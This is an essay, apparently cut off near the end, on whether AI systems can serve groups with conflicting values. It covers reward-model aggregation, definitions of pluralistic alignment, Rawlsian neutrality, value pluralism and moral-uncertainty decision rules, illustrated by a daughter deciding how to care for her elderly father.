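# Whether AI Systems Can Serve Groups with Different Values without Favouring One

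## What it means to serve several groups and favour none

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend and as their values require. Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI research that deals with systems whose users hold conflicting values, often on matters they care about a great deal. One language model (a program that learns from a large amount of text to write more) may answer religious and secular people, the old and the young, and families with opposite ideas of what relatives owe each other. Whoever trains the model determines how it treats those differences, on purpose or by accident. Proposals range from a single shared model with a stated rule for combining preferences to a separate model for every group. Some critics object that each arrangement contains a choice its designers have not stated.

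A woman writes that her father is 82 and can no longer manage alone, and that she has a job and two children. She asks what she should do. Many people could send the same message. Some of them believe that a grown child should take a parent in, and want help making the stairs safe, keeping track of medicines and dealing with a brother who never visits. Others believe that a good care home and regular visits fulfil a child's duty, and that no decent father would want his daughter to give up her work.

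When a woman asks a model about care for her elderly father, any answer implies something about whether she has a duty to take him in. Opening with care homes and their costs presents moving him in as the unusual choice, while opening with how to convert a spare room presents a care home that way. An even list of options treats taking him in as optional, which is wrong to someone who believes it is a duty. Refusing to answer helps nobody. The model could first ask the woman what she believes about family, but that suits people who are used to treating such beliefs as a personal choice better than people who are not.

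A preference group is a set of people whose judgments of a system's answers are more like each other's than like other people's. People who would welcome the advice about the spare room may be one such group. The answers they get from the model depend first on how developers train it.

### How comparisons become behaviour

After its initial training on text, a model can produce many answers to the woman's question, good and bad. Developers narrow them down with human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. Annotators see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one. Developers collect comparisons because people can recognise a good answer far more easily than they can write down what makes it good.

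No set of comparisons covers every answer a model might give. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a function r that gives any answer to a prompt a numerical score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over all the recorded pairs. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the care-home answer to the spare-room answer, the fitted gap between the two scores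 is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

The gap is 0.41 whether the 60% share comes from a hundred people who each lean slightly towards the care home or from sixty who are sure of it and forty who are sure of the opposite. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual understanding of the method, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one common truth. That assumption has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree, but it is a large one for the woman's question, and nobody can test it using comparisons pooled without a record of who made them.

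The last element is the policy, which is the trained model treated as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Developers train it to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure this drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training pushes towards reward.

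Suppose the starting model gave the two answers equal chances. With β at 1, the trained model recommends the care home 60% of the time, as the annotators did. With β at 5, this rises to 88%, and with β at 10, to 98%. The developer has then turned a modest majority among annotators into a nearly uniform answer, without ever considering the question of elderly parents.

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one ranking or choice. Fitting a single reward model does this, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. It most closely resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the other options. For a language model, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in exactly this order, provided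 that the developer has unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

### Three things "pluralistic" can mean

A developer may want to better serve people who disagree, but that goal is vague until someone specifies what the model should do differently. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal in three ways, and most later work uses its terms.

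An *Overton pluralistic* model must include every reasonable answer in its output. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about the father, the model would describe taking him in, paying for help in his own home, sharing the care among siblings and choosing a care home, with the case for each. It would leave out abandoning him. Somebody has to decide which answers count as reasonable, perhaps by surveying people and setting a minimum level of support. If they decide badly, the output creates false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-founded one.

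A *steerably pluralistic* model follows a perspective that someone has stated. The woman might add that in her family children look after their parents at home, and the whole answer should then follow from that commitment, without returning to care homes at the end. Here too somebody decides which perspectives the model will adopt, since few developers want one that will turn hateful on request. Broad labels can also lead to what Sorensen and colleagues call flattening, where an answer written "for a Catholic" or "for a Korean" is a caricature that few Catholics or Koreans would recognise. If the woman states no perspective, she gets the system's default answer.

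A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a given population would. If half of the population would advise taking the father in, 30% would advise paid help at home and 20% a care home, the model gives those answers in those proportions when asked repeatedly. This suits a researcher who uses a model to simulate an opinion survey. It is an odd way to give advice, because the woman asks once and receives one answer, in effect drawn by lot. The model also expresses harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer limits the whole distribution to answers that meet some standard of reasonableness.

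A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so calling a system "pluralistic" means little without specifying which behaviour is meant and whose views set the target. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show why the target matters with an arithmetic example that can be applied to the father. Suppose 80% of one group would take him in, and 20% of another group of the same size. A model that swapped the two figures would match the whole population exactly, at 50%, but misdescribe both groups badly.

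Wu and Bodhwani also reviewed 70 works that had appeared by October 2026, and found 29 that stated both a pluralistic goal and a real human population to measure it against. Some of the 29 pursued more than one combination of goal and population, for a total of 38. Eighteen combinations concerned matching shares, sixteen concerned following a stated perspective, and only four concerned covering the range of views. All four treated a population as a whole. Under the review's criteria, no one had yet checked whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country, or of a particular age or faith, consider reasonable. This gap is notable because many people who ask for a fair answer probably picture a list of the options for an ageing parent.

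### Disagreement, plural values and uncertainty

"People disagree", "there are many values" and "nobody knows who is right" are separate claims, and a designer needs to respond to each differently. Writers on this subject often treat them as one claim.

Disagreement about what people owe their elderly parents is a fact about people, which a survey can establish. Value pluralism is the claim that there are several basic values, which can conflict and do not all reduce to one. It could be true even in a village where everyone agreed. A daughter there might still find that her father's comfort and her own work are both real goods and that no arrangement gives her both in full. Moral uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about what is right. There may be exactly one right answer to how much a child owes a parent, but no one has established it. A careful person might then give a credence (degree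 of belief) of 0.7 to the view that the duty is strong, and keep listening to arguments. Further argument could in principle remove the uncertainty, but it would not make the father's comfort and the daughter's work compatible.

Political philosophers have met the same problem in debates about religious toleration. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, asks why anyone should treat a judgment opposed to their own as legitimate, and finds three possible grounds: more than one judgment can be right, no judgment is right or wrong, or the matter is too uncertain to rule the other side out. Value pluralism supplies the first ground and moral uncertainty the third. The second belongs to neither, although people often mistake it for pluralism. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, which defends using several incompatible measures of fairness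 at once, distinguish pluralism from relativism, the view that all values are equally valid.

Dai and Xiao are less careful in moving from disagreement to pluralism. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tend to favour dividing things by equity, while people from collectivist cultures put more weight on equality and need. They combine this with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's thesis that basic human values can be irreconcilable, and conclude that the clash between fairness measures reflects a genuine plurality of values. But the research shows only that people disagree, which we would also expect if one side were mistaken or if the truth about fairness were still unknown. The argument therefore depends entirely on Berlin's thesis, which needs its own defence.

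Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer also combines two different tests. An answer qualifies if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The first test concerns uncertainty and the second concerns disagreement, so the definition admits both good arguments that hardly anyone has heard and popular errors. It also allows further restrictions, such as safety rules, which a developer can use to exclude a popular error, but only by making a judgment that part of the population rejects.

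A designer who sees only disagreement between users has a problem of fairness, and can consider voting, bargaining or treating groups separately. A designer who is uncertain which values are right has reason to hedge, even if every user agrees. And if the values really are plural, even a single user may need help choosing between two goods, and counting other people's preferences won't provide it.

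### Neutral in procedure, in aim or in effect

"Favour none" is as ambiguous as "pluralistic". AI researchers now borrow their distinctions from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who asked how a state could be fair to citizens whose religions and philosophies will never agree. Rawls called a religion or philosophy that covers life as a whole a "comprehensive doctrine".

A method has neutrality of procedure if it can be justified without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to thin ones, such as impartiality and consistency, that everyone affected already shares. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) quotes a passage in which Rawls says that a state has neutrality of aim if none of its actions is meant to advance one comprehensive doctrine over another. Rawls was writing about states, but the paper argues that the same principles apply to private AI developers.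 Neutrality of effect, which Rawls thought was impossible to achieve, concerns what happens to each group and its way of life afterwards, whatever anyone intended.

Rawls claimed only that his theory of justice was neutral in aim. He denied that it was neutral in procedure, because its principles rest on substantive ideas about persons and society. Rudisill, however, reads the theory as neutral in both respects.

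The earlier example of the hundred annotators shows that a system can be neutral in one sense but not in another. Suppose the developer chose them by lot, counted every comparison once and had no opinion about care homes. Impartiality alone is enough to justify the procedure, and the aim is neutral too. With β at 5, though, the forty people who favour taking the father in get the answer they prefer about one time in nine. The developer could correct this by counting each of their comparisons one and a half times. The forty would then weigh as much as the sixty, the gap in reward would disappear, and each side would get its answer half the time. That would make the effect neutral by this measure, but the procedure would no longer be neutral, because the extra weight rests on the moral argument that groups rather than persons deserve equal shares, which the sixty may well reject. Whether the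 aim would still be neutral depends on why the developer added the weight.

Good intentions are a weak test of neutrality. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten imagines legislators who establish a state church only because they expect a link with the majority religion to make the government more effective. They take no view on whether the church's teaching is true. Their aim and justification are neutral, but the policy favours one religion. A company would likewise favour the majority if it made the majority's idea of family duty its AI system's standard answer just to reduce complaints.

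Effects are also hard to use as a test, because whether they are equal depends on the baseline, and the annotators have already supplied two candidates, equal shares for persons and equal shares for groups. Patten proposes asking whether the policy itself gives rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance. For the woman's question, the advice on converting the spare room would need to be as detailed and practical as the advice on reading a care-home contract. Patten's proposal does not settle which advice should come first when she has told the model nothing about her beliefs.

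## Value pluralism: choosing between goods that share no common measure

Value pluralists think that the father's comfort and the daughter's career share no common measure. On their view, however much the model knows about the family, it can't add up the value of each arrangement and suggest the one with the higher total first.

Isaiah Berlin gave value pluralism its best-known statement. His *Two Concepts of Liberty* describes ordinary life as full of choices between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", where pursuing one means sacrificing some of another. He adds that anyone who grades all values on one scale treats moral decision as a job that a slide rule could in principle do. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he calls it a conceptual truth that some great goods cannot coexist. Bernard Williams (1981) agrees in *Conflicts of Values*, concluding that nobody can conceive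 of a world where all conflict between values has ended and nothing of value has been lost.

Two goods can be incompatible and still share a common measure. A person with £100 may be unable to buy both a coat and a train ticket, but can still compare them exactly by price. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) accept the stronger claim that some conflicts can be settled neither by a common measure nor by a general rule of priority, such as "duty to parents always comes before work".

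### Why this is not relativism

Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, an extract from his last essay, distinguishes pluralism from relativism, which he compares to a difference in taste over milk in coffee, where there is nothing to discuss. On his view, the values that human beings can pursue are objective and limited in number ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and people with enough imagination can understand why someone else lives by a value they do not share. Pluralism also differs from tolerance, because understanding a value does not commit anyone to putting up with the result. Berlin thought that he could understand how people came to believe in Nazism, and also that others had to fight it, by war if necessary.

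First Things' *The One and the Many* objects that value pluralism collapses into relativism, because if people must simply choose among several true moralities, "true" can only mean "true for me". The objection works if "simply choose" means choosing without reasons. Berlin's more rhetorical passages suggest that reading, but he and Williams later rejected it outright.

AI researchers often confuse pluralism with relativism. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define a value. But in their own account of pluralism, they describe values as "culturally relative", which Berlin spent much of his career denying. If values were relative to cultures, a developer could only record what each culture prefers. A pluralist developer can say that a son who leaves his father in a freezing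 flat to save money has done wrong, even if his neighbours would all do the same.

### The small-improvement argument

The word "incommensurable" has several meanings in this literature, and some disputes arise because writers switch between them. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes incommensurable values, which no single unit can measure, from incomparable options. Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive ranking relation holds between them.

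Two goods can be comparable even if they share no common measure. Ancient Greek mathematicians found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, yet the diagonal is longer. Likewise, a kind nurse can be better for the father than a careless one even though no unit measures how much better. Every comparison also needs what Chang calls a covering consideration, which is the respect in which the options are compared. The care home may clearly be better than the spare room for medical safety, while the two are hard to rank as ways for this family to live.

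Could an overall ranking be there all the same, perhaps a tie? The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out the tie. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics, illustrated it with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. For the father it goes like this:

1. Overall, the care home is neither better nor worse than the spare room.
2. The same care home with a larger garden is better than the care home as it is.
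3. The care home with the larger garden is still not better than the spare room.
4. So the care home and the spare room are not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equals must also be better than the other. If both arrangements were worth 70, a garden worth 1 would raise the improved home to 71 and settle the choice. Most people who find the original choice hard do not think a garden settles it.

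A reward model cannot represent this pattern, because it scores each answer with a real number, and two real numbers are either equal or unequal, with one larger than the other. Suppose that the two answers tie and that an edit adds a tenth of a point to the care-home answer. With β at 10, the trained model then gives that answer 73% of the time instead of half the time, so the garden makes it favour the care home.

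The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reviews three main competitors to the argument. One is ignorance. Perhaps either the spare room or the care home is better, and nobody can tell which. Someone who can't tell would stay undecided about the garden too, so steps 1 and 3 may reflect a lack of knowledge. The philosopher John Broome and others prefer vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that the care home is better. Broome's main argument rests on a principle about comparatives to which several philosophers have found counterexamples. The vagueness view has other support, including its economy, since everyone already accepts that words are vague.

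Ruth Chang, by contrast, accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. She argues that they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equal". In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that the usual three relations suit quantities such as length and weight but not values. Her standard example, from *The Possibility of Parity*, is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative.

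To show that such pairs are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. She argues that a small step along one dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. One could construct a similar series of care homes, ending with one that neglects its residents.

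In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) thinks Chang's argument for parity has the same form as an old puzzle, in which taking one grain from a heap never stops it being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. The puzzle exploits the vagueness of "heap", and Elson thinks Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". Chang replies that the phrase is not vague, but Elson rejects this defence. If Elson is right, parity loses its best-known proof, but it could still be the best description of the cases.

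Wlodek Rabinowicz gives the most useful account of parity for people who disagree. He holds that one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if reason permits preferring either. Two daughters in the same circumstances could then make opposite choices about whether to take their fathers in. Neither would be making a mistake that others have to tolerate, and the answer would not depend on culture. But this account does not help a group that believes reason or God requires taking the father in, because telling them that the two arrangements are on a par means telling them that they are wrong.

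### What a pluralist can say to the daughter

Williams saw that his view left a problem about how to act, and warned that a pluralist could become "a rueful spectator of political change". A daughter who has to make a decision by Friday faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

His later reply with Berlin answers part of it. George Crowder, a political theorist, had argued that under pluralism reasons cannot determine a choice, which leaves only preference. Berlin and Williams say that Crowder confuses two claims. They think it obviously true that reason does not require any single value to win every conflict, but obviously false that reason can never help decide a particular conflict. Justice should often, but not always, prevail over loyalty, and reasonable people can discuss which should prevail in a given case. A priority rule would be no more rational, since people who disagree about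 cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

This is persuasive, within limits. If the father is frightened of strangers and the daughter's employer will give her a year's leave, the case for the spare room is strong, and we can see that without a common measure for fear and salary. Berlin and Williams also accept that simple, publishable rules sometimes serve public policy better than individual judgment does, but they think no mechanical procedure can determine which matters need rules and which need judgment. A company that answers millions of people has some of the same reasons as a government to prefer rules.

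Even a good choice can leave a loss that nothing makes up for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports that the philosopher David Wiggins distinguished ordinary conflicts, where values have no general rate of exchange but the options at hand can still be ranked, from tragic ones, where no ranking is true even in the particular case. Regret is poor evidence of which kind of conflict someone faces. James Griffin pointed out that a person can choose the better option and still miss what they gave up, because nothing else replaces it.

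Raz thought that for some goods, the refusal to compare is part of the good itself. He imagined someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, which in his view shows that having a companion partly consists in not putting a price on them. Some families feel the same about an old parent, and a table of care options by monthly cost would offend them. Chang has a good objection to the theory, which is that many people who would never sell a friendship would gladly pay to have one. If the two were truly incomparable, people would refuse both trades, so the friendship seems to be worth much more than the money, though the table would still offend these families.

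Sometimes two options remain after discussion ends. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a choice between them can be justified. Amartya Sen holds that it is enough to pick an option that is not worse than any other. Raz similarly thinks that reasons for each option justify taking either. Chang requires a positive relation between the options, so she thinks a choice can be justified when they are on a par but not when they are truly incomparable. For Sen and Raz, the daughter can reasonably take her father in or not, and Chang would agree provided that the two options are on a par.

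Being permitted to choose either of two options that are on a par can lead to a worse result over a series of choices. Suppose that in March the model recommends the spare room over a good care home, and the two are on a par. By May the good home is full, the daughter asks again, and the model recommends a slightly worse home, which is also on a par with the spare room. Each answer was defensible, but she now has a worse care home than the one available in March. Broome replies that choosing the spare room in March was already choosing it over any worse home, so she should stick to it unless she repudiates that decision. Chang replies that a person who commits to an option creates new reasons to continue with it. Both replies assume that the earlier choice was the chooser's own. This is true of the daughter, but a model that begins each conversation afresh has no earlier choice of its own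 and would have to ask her what she has already decided.

### Whether plural values call for toleration

Many people who want AI systems to make room for every group cite value pluralism as the reason. Political theorists have argued for decades over whether value pluralism gives states a reason to do the same.

Berlin wrote that pluralism entails a measure of "negative" liberty, meaning freedom from interference by others. William Galston developed this into an argument that Arneson's *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* summarises and rejects: goods are many and incommensurable, so people should be free to live as they choose as long as they do not harm others in certain ways. The inference is the problem, because the premise is about goods and the conclusion is about who may decide. A government could agree that piety and independence are both real goods with no common measure,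 and still promote piety. Its citizens would lose some independence, but pluralists themselves say that every arrangement involves some loss.

Crowder made a similar point in 1994, asking why a pluralist should not choose the illiberal option. Berlin and Williams answered that anybody can ask this, including liberals, and that nothing in pluralism makes it especially hard to answer. Their reply shows that a pluralist can be a liberal, but not that a pluralist ought to be one. They also granted that the connections between pluralism and tolerance are "by no means simple", and they rejected the particular argument from pluralism to tolerance that Crowder had attacked. Crowder has since changed his position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* now lists him with Berlin and Galston among those who use plural values to justify a liberal political system.

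Reason's *What's the Big Idea?* (1996), a review of John Gray's book on Berlin, reports that Gray takes ultimate values to be objective, conflicting and sometimes beyond rational comparison. Gray concluded that liberty therefore has no general priority over the goods that less liberal ways of life protect. Derek Parfit, in *Isaiah Berlin* (1991), says that Gray confuses incommensurable things with incomparable ones, since things without a precise common scale can still be better or worse than one another, or imprecisely equal. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books also objected to Gray's equation of the two. Parfit's distinction lets a pluralist compare a liberal society with an illiberal one, but it doesn't settle which is better.

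Those who argue from pluralism to toleration seem to add a further premise. Berlin writes in his last essay that toleration follows if pluralism is valid *and* if respect is possible between systems of values that are not necessarily hostile to each other. Hedoin, in *Pluralism and Progress*, reads Williams as reaching liberalism by asking what makes political power legitimate under modern conditions. Bourke (2011) notes that pluralist theorists defend a variety of political views, as one would expect if their conclusions depended mostly on the added premises.

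Value pluralism is a claim about values, so it doesn't by itself show that groups should be treated equally. A developer who gives all groups equal room and calls this "principled pluralism" needs a further premise. It might be that a company has no authority to settle family duties for its customers, or that people who pay the same for a service are entitled to equally useful answers. Either could be a good reason, but it would be just as good if all values reduced to happiness. Two groups may share every value and differ only about which matters more for an old man with a bad hip. Another group may hold that duty to parents always outranks everything else. Berlin and Williams deny that there are such priority rules, so an AI system built on pluralist principles would have to treat that group's central belief as a mistake.

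### Must a system that chooses also weigh?

Reasoned judgment without a common scale may work differently for a machine trained to maximise a number than for a person. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no fixed formal statement of human values can keep a highly capable AI system aligned, for three reasons: facts about what people choose do not establish what is right, values are plural, and a widely used system changes the world its designers wrote the statement for. The second reason bears on the daughter's question.

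A common technical answer to plural values is to avoid combining them into a single score. The designer scores each option separately on each value and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. Spizzirri grants that this represents plural values better than a single score does, but says that it only postpones the difficulty. When the system acts, it must still choose one option from the frontier. It can weight the values implicitly, which brings back the common measure; choose arbitrarily, which means giving up the claim that the system is aligned; or ask a human every time, which does not scale.

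Some invented scores out of ten show how much of this is right.

| Arrangement | Father's comfort | Daughter's work |
|---|---|---|
| Spare room | 9 | 3 |
| Paid help at his home | 5 | 5 |
| Good care home | 4 | 8 |
| Worse care home | 3 | 7 |

The worse care home is ruled out because the good one scores higher on both counts. The other three options are on the frontier. If the system adds the two scores with a weight of w on comfort and 1 − w on work, the spare room scores highest when w is above 0.5 and the good care home when it is below. At exactly 0.5, both score 6. Paid help scores 5 whatever the weights are, so it is never chosen.

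A system that recommended paid help would therefore not be maximising any weighted sum of these scores, even implicitly. It might be following a rule that each person must get at least 5. Such a rule sets how much of each good is enough, without setting how much comfort makes up for a lost hour of work. Spizzirri could answer that somebody still had to set the two thresholds and could not derive them from the scores. This part of the argument is sound, because choosing between options on a frontier requires a value judgment from outside it, but that judgment need not be a hidden exchange rate.

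An earlier step in the argument also needs more support. Spizzirri says that a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, puts all outcomes in one order, and that Berlin's pluralism denies that such an order exists. But as Chang explains, options without a common unit may still be ranked from best to worst, and numbers can record that ranking without measuring the distances between options. Showing that no complete order exists requires the small-improvement argument, or something like it, and a reply to those who attribute the hard cases to ignorance or vagueness.

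A pluralist who follows Berlin and Williams will add a fourth way to choose to the three listed, which is to decide the case on the reasons that bear on it. Spizzirri considers a similar reply, that people might hold higher-order preferences about how to resolve conflicts, and objects that those preferences also conflict, which starts an infinite regress. The regress is a problem only for someone who thinks that every judgment needs a higher rule, and Berlin and Williams do not think so.

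It is harder to say whether a trained model can judge in this way. Current methods give Spizzirri a good deal of support. A reward model reduces each answer to one number. Even Dai and Xiao, who want developers to keep contradictory measures of fairness, combine them in a training objective that is a weighted sum of losses, and somebody has to set the weights. Written principles do not avoid the problem. Spizzirri observes that telling a model to be helpful and harmless states a conflict without resolving it, so the priority is settled during training, somewhere in the network where even the designers cannot read it. A pluralist can reply that nobody can read a wise aunt's priorities either. People trust her because her reasons hold up when they question her about one case after another. They could question a model in the same way, though its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced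 its answer.

The model would also have to distinguish hard choices from easy ones. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that agents relying on multi-objective optimisation, the family of methods that produces Pareto frontiers, are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. One reason may be that these methods treat every option on the frontier as an efficient trade-off, whether or not the choice is hard. Suppose a fifth arrangement, such as leaving the father alone with a weekly phone call, were added to the list above with scores of 1 for comfort and 9 for work. No other arrangement scores that high for work, so it would join the spare room and the care home on the frontier, even though almost no one would find it a hard choice.

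When a choice really is hard, Spizzirri's two other ways of handling it look less bad than they first did. If the options are on a par, picking either is justified and abandons nothing. Asking a human scales well when that human is the daughter, who is already in the conversation and whose decision it largely is, although her father should have a say too. Picking is more troubling when one model does it for everybody. If the model always picks the care home, it settles the matter for every family that asks, including those who never thought the options were on a par, whereas the daughter settles it only for her own family.

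## Moral uncertainty: treating rival value systems as hypotheses

A developer who is unsure what the daughter owes her father could borrow a method from engineers, who estimate the probability of a flood and build accordingly. Some philosophers want to treat moral theories the same way, as hypotheses, each with a credence, so that people can act sensibly before anyone knows which theory is true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord develop the idea at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). AI researchers have since built versions of it into software, and some of them use it to settle disagreements between groups of people, which is a different problem from being unsure which theory is true.

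### Expected choiceworthiness and the problem of scale

An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Where different theories' scores are comparable, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of its scores weighted by credence:

EC(A) = C₁·CW₁(A) + C₂·CW₂(A) + … + Cₙ·CWₙ(A)

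C₁ is the credence in theory 1, and CW₁(A) is that theory's score for option A. The formula copies the standard rule for acting on uncertain facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people use the same decision rule for many kinds of uncertain proposition, so an exception for moral propositions would be arbitrary.

The rule weighs stakes as well as probabilities, so it can recommend an option that is wrong according to every theory. In one of the book's cases, Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare matters a good deal and that it does not matter at all. One of her options is extremely wrong if chimpanzees matter, another is extremely wrong if they do not, and a compromise is slightly wrong either way. She is certain that the compromise is wrong, yet it seems to be what a conscientious person would choose.

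Suppose the developer has a credence of 0.6 in a welfare view, which ranks arrangements by how well everyone's life goes, and 0.4 in a duty view, under which children must take in their parents.

| | Credence | Care home | Spare room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Duty view | 0.4 | 0 | 100 |

The care home's expected choiceworthiness is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the spare room's is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the spare room wins even though the view that favours it is less likely to be true. That is reasonable if breaking the duty is ten times as serious on the duty view as choosing the worse life is on the welfare view. But perhaps somebody just scored one theory's options out of 10 and the other's out of 100. If the developer divides each theory's scores by the gap between its best and worst option, the care home wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

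Neither theory contains the information needed to settle which calculation is right. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change any comparison within the theory, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. The problem arises even between similar theories. Utilitarians add up well-being, while prioritarians give extra weight to the worse off, for instance by adding up the square roots of people's lifetime well-being. MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that gives someone nine more years of life. For a sixteen-year-old, the gain is 9 units on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 unit on the prioritarian view, which suggests an exchange rate of nine to one. For a sixty-four-year-old, the gain is still 9 on the utilitarian view but only about 0.54 on the prioritarian view, which suggests a rate of more than sixteen to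 one. Other theories may have no such units. The book suggests that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, but that asking which gap is larger makes no sense within it.

If there is no fact about how two theories' scores compare, MacAskill and colleagues want each theory to have influence only in proportion to its credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, as in the 0.6 to 0.4 calculation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. The two methods make the same choice when there are two options, but can differ when there are more. For example, a strict theory might score five of ten care arrangements at 1 and five at 0, while a lenient theory scores nine at 1 and one at 0. Their ranges are equal, but the strict theory's scores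 are more spread out, so they have more effect on the total unless the variances are equalised.

The developer must still decide which options to include in the calculation. Equalising only within the daughter's question means that a theory on which the matter is trivial gets as much influence as one on which it is grave. Equalising over all possible decisions avoids this, but nobody has a list of them. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues more generally that, on very minimal definitions of a moral theory, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and any rule for acting under moral uncertainty must produce some pathological results.

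### How a minority view fares

The choice of rule matters most to a view with less than half the credence, like the duty view here. Suppose that the daughter could also pay for help in her father's own home, and that this scores 9 on the welfare view and 90 on the duty view, so that it is nearly the best option on both. The rules philosophers have proposed then give these results:

| Rule | Care home or spare room | With paid help added |
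|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | Spare room | Paid help |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variance | Care home | Paid help |
| Favourite theory | Care home | Care home |
| Borda count | Care home | Care home |
| Moral parliament | Care home | Probably paid help |
| Nash bargaining | Lottery, 60% care home | Paid help |

The "favourite theory" approach means acting on whichever moral theory has the highest credence, so a minority view has no influence, whatever the stakes. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, split evenly between ten varieties, and 10% in egoism. Egoism is then the favourite theory, and the person must do what it recommends even when all ten varieties of utilitarianism forbid it.

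For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda count, the voting rule that reward-model training implicitly follows. For each theory, they take the number of options ranked below a given option, subtract the number ranked above it, and multiply the result by the credence in that theory. The option's score is the sum over all the theories. The care home gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, paid help gets 0 and the spare room gets −0.4. The count doesn't reflect that paid help is almost as good as the best option on both views, so MacAskill and colleagues use it only when rankings are all they have.

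In those cases a minority view does better than under the favourite-theory rule, because its choices below the first also count. One of the book's examples is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside will riot if the court acquits him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, a retrial second and acquittal third; 34% in one with the order retrial, acquittal, conviction; and 31% in one with the order acquittal, retrial, conviction. Under the favourite-theory rule she would convict. Under the Borda count she would order a retrial, which no theory ranks last.

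MacAskill and colleagues also require that raising the credence in a theory never makes the outcome worse by that theory's own standard. The Borda count meets this requirement, but every method that always chooses an option when it beats each of the others in head-to-head comparisons violates it. They describe a military commander whose credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4. Under a popular head-to-head method, the winning plan then changes from one that the theory ranks second to one that it ranks third.

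The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord, gives minority theories bargaining power. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote. In the version that Newberry and Ord favour, delegates negotiate as if the winner will be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This makes even a small party worth bargaining with, since it would have a chance of winning. The option with the most votes is actually chosen, so that a fringe option never wins by luck.

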